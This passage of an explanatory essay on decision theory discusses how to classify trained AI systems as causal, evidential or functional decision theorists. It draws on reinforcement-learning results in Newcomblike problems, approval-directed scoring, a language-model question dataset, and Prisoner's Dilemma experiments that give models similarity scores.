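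The successor's label depends on when we assign it. At noon, the agent satisfies Sjölander's definition of CDT, with the rewrite as her act. At three o'clock, if the predictor scanned her after the rewrite, she takes one box, which that definition does not allow. In Sjölander's equations, her decision theory has changed. Garrabrant's cube and the two-axis scheme have a similar difficulty, because the successor is updateful about everything the agent knew before noon and updateless about what it learns later. Classifying the successor requires the time of the rewrite, which none of the three schemes includes.

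## Telling which theory a trained system follows

All these criteria apply to an agent whose decision formula someone has written down, but nobody writes one for a trained system. Its developers supply examples or a way of scoring its outputs, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it does well. Anyone classifying such a system as causal, evidential or functional has to rely on its training or its choices.

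### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have earned high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in problems where the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as its action. Its motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it normally. If they know it always drives cautiously, they cut in front of it and its journeys take longer. The results from the random days therefore overstate how well a policy of always driving cautiously would do.

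The learners in the paper are "value-based", which means they keep a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. An epsilon-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but picks at random a small share of the time. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates, and chooses the action with the highest estimate more often as training goes on.

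In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not which act it will draw. If the learner takes one box with probability p, he fills box B with probability p. A full box B is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5, so the expected rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But for any value of p, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one. A learner that keeps exploring therefore comes to take both boxes more often, which lowers p. If it settles on a policy at all, that policy is two-boxing, which earns 5.

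Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a learner's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, every act it still takes must be the best act given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards vary smoothly with the learner's probabilities, but it may not be the best policy, and the learner may not reach it.

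In Death in Damascus, some learners never settle. If a learner earns 10 for avoiding Death, who knows the learner's probability of going to each city, the best policy and the only ratifiable one is to choose Damascus and Aleppo half the time each. An epsilon-greedy learner can't adopt this policy because it always favours one city, but a softmax learner can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and softmax learners reliably found it in simulations if they narrowed their choices slowly enough.

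Bell and colleagues construct a different problem, with three actions, on which softmax learners fail. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and a softmax learner near that mixture tends to move away from it. They also simulated epsilon-greedy learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The learners kept changing which move they favoured, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the frequency with which these learners play each move never settles either.

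### The same learner can look causal or evidential

A learner that ends up taking both boxes looks like a causal agent because of how it explores, although it has no beliefs about causes. When it draws an act at random from its policy, the prediction stays the same whichever act comes up, so its record of rewards resembles the results of the randomised trial that causal decision theory requires.

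If the predictor instead foresees each individual act with 99 per cent accuracy, including the random ones, the learner will receive much higher rewards after taking one box. The same program will therefore learn to take one box, as an evidential agent would. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem, because the reward now depends on the policy only through the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an earlier abstract, reports that basic learners chose the act with the higher expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma.

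The result also depends on what the learner evaluates and how much it explores. Some learners estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts, and earlier studies found that these usually end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. A learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough may keep taking one box forever, because it never discovers that two-boxing yields an extra 5.

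So neither label describes the learning rule. Ratifiability describes where these learners can settle, but philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it, and a learner that cycles forever doesn't satisfy it.

### Who scores the agent, and on what

Bell and colleagues' learners receive their reward directly from the world. In Oesterheld (2019), *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, an overseer scores the agent after it acts, and the agent tries to get the highest score. The score is the overseer's estimate of how much utility the act achieved, given the act a and whatever else the overseer observes, o. The overseer can calculate it in two ways:

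Evidential overseer: E[U | a, o]

Causal overseer: E[U | do(a), o]

The agent can likewise maximise its expected score either by conditioning on its act or by intervening on it. The combined system therefore contains two decision theories, and Oesterheld asks which one determines the system's behaviour.

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, a causal overseer and an evidential one give the same score, because they learn nothing more from the agent's act. The agent's own theory then determines whether it takes one box or both.

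If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's choice. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so even a causal agent will take one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an evidential agent will take both boxes.

This forces a causal overseer to choose between an accurate score and the incentive she wants. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees that it has probably made about $900,000. But if she gives it that score, she rewards one-boxing, which she considers a mistake.

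Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either CDT or EDT, so the result does not identify which theory an actual learner follows. But it shows that one-boxing may reveal more about the scorer than about the agent. This matters for language models because a person who grades a model's written answer to Newcomb's problem sees only that answer, and no real boxes or money are involved.

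### Asking language models

Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems in 2024. It separates capability questions from attitude questions, which a single score would mix up. Capability questions have correct answers and test whether a model can work out what follows in a problem or what a given theory recommends. One example is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she enters a room to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Attitude questions present a choice on which the theories disagree, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

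In the original scores, which describe models that developers have since replaced, more capable models tended to give more evidential answers. Anthropic found the same correlation when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about that model's system card, adds that Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos came close to the maximum capability score but was far from always choosing the evidential answer. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT.

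Yudkowsky suspects that the trend is towards something like FDT, and that a test designed to separate EDT from CDT measures it poorly. One of the dataset's developers replied that EDT and FDT agree on nearly all the questions, so the correlation fits both readings equally well. The dataset has very few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that EDT recommends abstaining in realistic versions. A few questions, including versions of XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, separate EDT from updateless theories. The developers tentatively plan to add more of these and measure updatelessness separately.

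The questions on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT are a better test of Yudkowsky's suggestion. Cooper found 17, excluding questions that also measure something else. On 13 of these, EDT and FDT give the same answer, so the model departed from both. Only two were cases where updateless theories, including FDT, disagree with ordinary EDT, so the departures look more like inconsistency than like FDT. One of the 13, for example, resembles a smoking lesion problem in which an FDT agent and an evidential agent with the tickle defence would both smoke, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining.

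Cooper also gives an example of the questions set aside. An AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The dataset counts this as the causal answer, but someone could give it because they don't think a warning is needed.

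### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to its own. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples for each decision.

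When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which mixed the two acts at every level. Adding the percentage produced these results:

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0 per cent, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent |
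| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80 per cent similarity (70 per cent of the time), and falls to zero above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixes throughout, with cooperation rising slowly |

Many of the models' written calculations use the score s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2s points and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. The threshold is the same if the other player otherwise cooperates some of the time.

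Changing the payoffs changed the models' behaviour roughly as this calculation predicts. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 or 10 points, and defecting against a cooperator was worth 1 point more, the threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached a level between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behaviour. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at about 50 per cent similarity.

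The calculation is less accurate with three players. In a public goods game, a player who contributes loses a net half point and gives each of the others half a point. If each of the other two follows the player's choice with probability s, contributing is again better when s is above one half. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Gemma contributed only at 100 per cent similarity.

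The models' choices also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

In another test, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing two sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high, and only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as uninformative. Kundu and colleagues take this as a sign that a score can work as a persuasive label. That seems right, but the prompt also gave the score as the percentage similarity between the other agent's decision-making and the model's. A model that believed this and ignored the explanation would have had an evidential reason to cooperate.

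Finally, five of the models played each other using similarity scores based on their actual answers to other tests. The average payoff was 1.73 points when the score came from moral choices, but only 1.02, close to the payoff for universal defection, when it came from expert-level academic questions. When the models judged their own similarity on the academic questions by reading each other's answers and reasoning, the average rose to 1.62. They rated themselves as much more alike than their answers showed.

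### From choices back to theories

A model that cooperates with a similar model may be following EDT or FDT. It may also care about the other player, or reproduce what people have written about such games. In the similarity study, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. A player who valued the other's points more than half as much as their own would therefore cooperate even at 0 per cent similarity. Six of the models always defected there, so a fixed concern of that strength can't explain their cooperation at higher similarity. A concern that grows with similarity could still explain the results, although the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentions the players' joint welfare.

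Imitation is harder to rule out. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its rate better than any other factor. Across four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. It is more plausible that training changed how readily these models cooperate than that the two companies' models swapped decision theories.

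Each pair of explanations needs a test on which they disagree:

| Explanations | Test | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| EDT or FDT | XOR blackmail in an unfamiliar story | EDT pays, FDT refuses |
| EDT or concern for the other | A Prisoner's Dilemma with a close match whose points the experimenter will discard | EDT cooperates, concern gives no reason to |
| FDT or concern for the other | The same game with an exact copy | FDT cooperates, concern gives no reason to |
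| EDT or imitation | A Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 90 per cent, played at 80 per cent similarity | EDT defects, an imitator of "similar players cooperate" cooperates |
| FDT or imitation | Counterfactual mugging in several unfamiliar stories | FDT always pays, imitation varies with the wording |
| Concern or imitation | A game where the act labelled "cooperate" hurts the other player | Concern avoids it, imitation chooses it |

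In the fourth test, mutual cooperation could give each player 10 points and mutual defection 9, while a lone defector would get 19 and a lone cooperator nothing. Kundu and colleagues only lowered the threshold, by making cooperation more rewarding, and a model that merely tends to cooperate when there is more to gain might have responded the same way. Raising the threshold would distinguish that tendency from the calculation. In the second and third tests, the experimenter has to make clear that the players' choices will still match even though one player's points don't count.

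The first test can identify an ordinary evidential agent. Refusing to pay isn't enough to identify a functional agent, because agents that follow several other theories would also refuse. A game against an exact copy would rule out CDT, but updateless EDT would be much harder to rule out.

A model's choice also depends on its beliefs. Some of the models in the similarity study assumed that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 2s points and defecting 3 − 2s, so an evidential agent should cooperate only if the similarity is above 75 per cent, rather than 50. An evidential model with this belief would defect at 70 per cent similarity, and an observer could mistake it for a causal one. Asking the model to predict the other player's choice after each of its own possible choices would help to separate its beliefs from its theory.

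The same model can also reason differently from one sample to the next. At 80 per cent similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in one sample after calculating that cooperation was worth 1.6 points and defection 1.4. In another, it argued that defection was dominant for both players, and defected. GPT-5.4 mini was more consistent. Even at 100 per cent similarity, it wrote that both players would reason alike, concluded that both would defect, and defected. A causal agent reasons this way about a copy, but a model that had only learned the textbook answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma would write the same thing.
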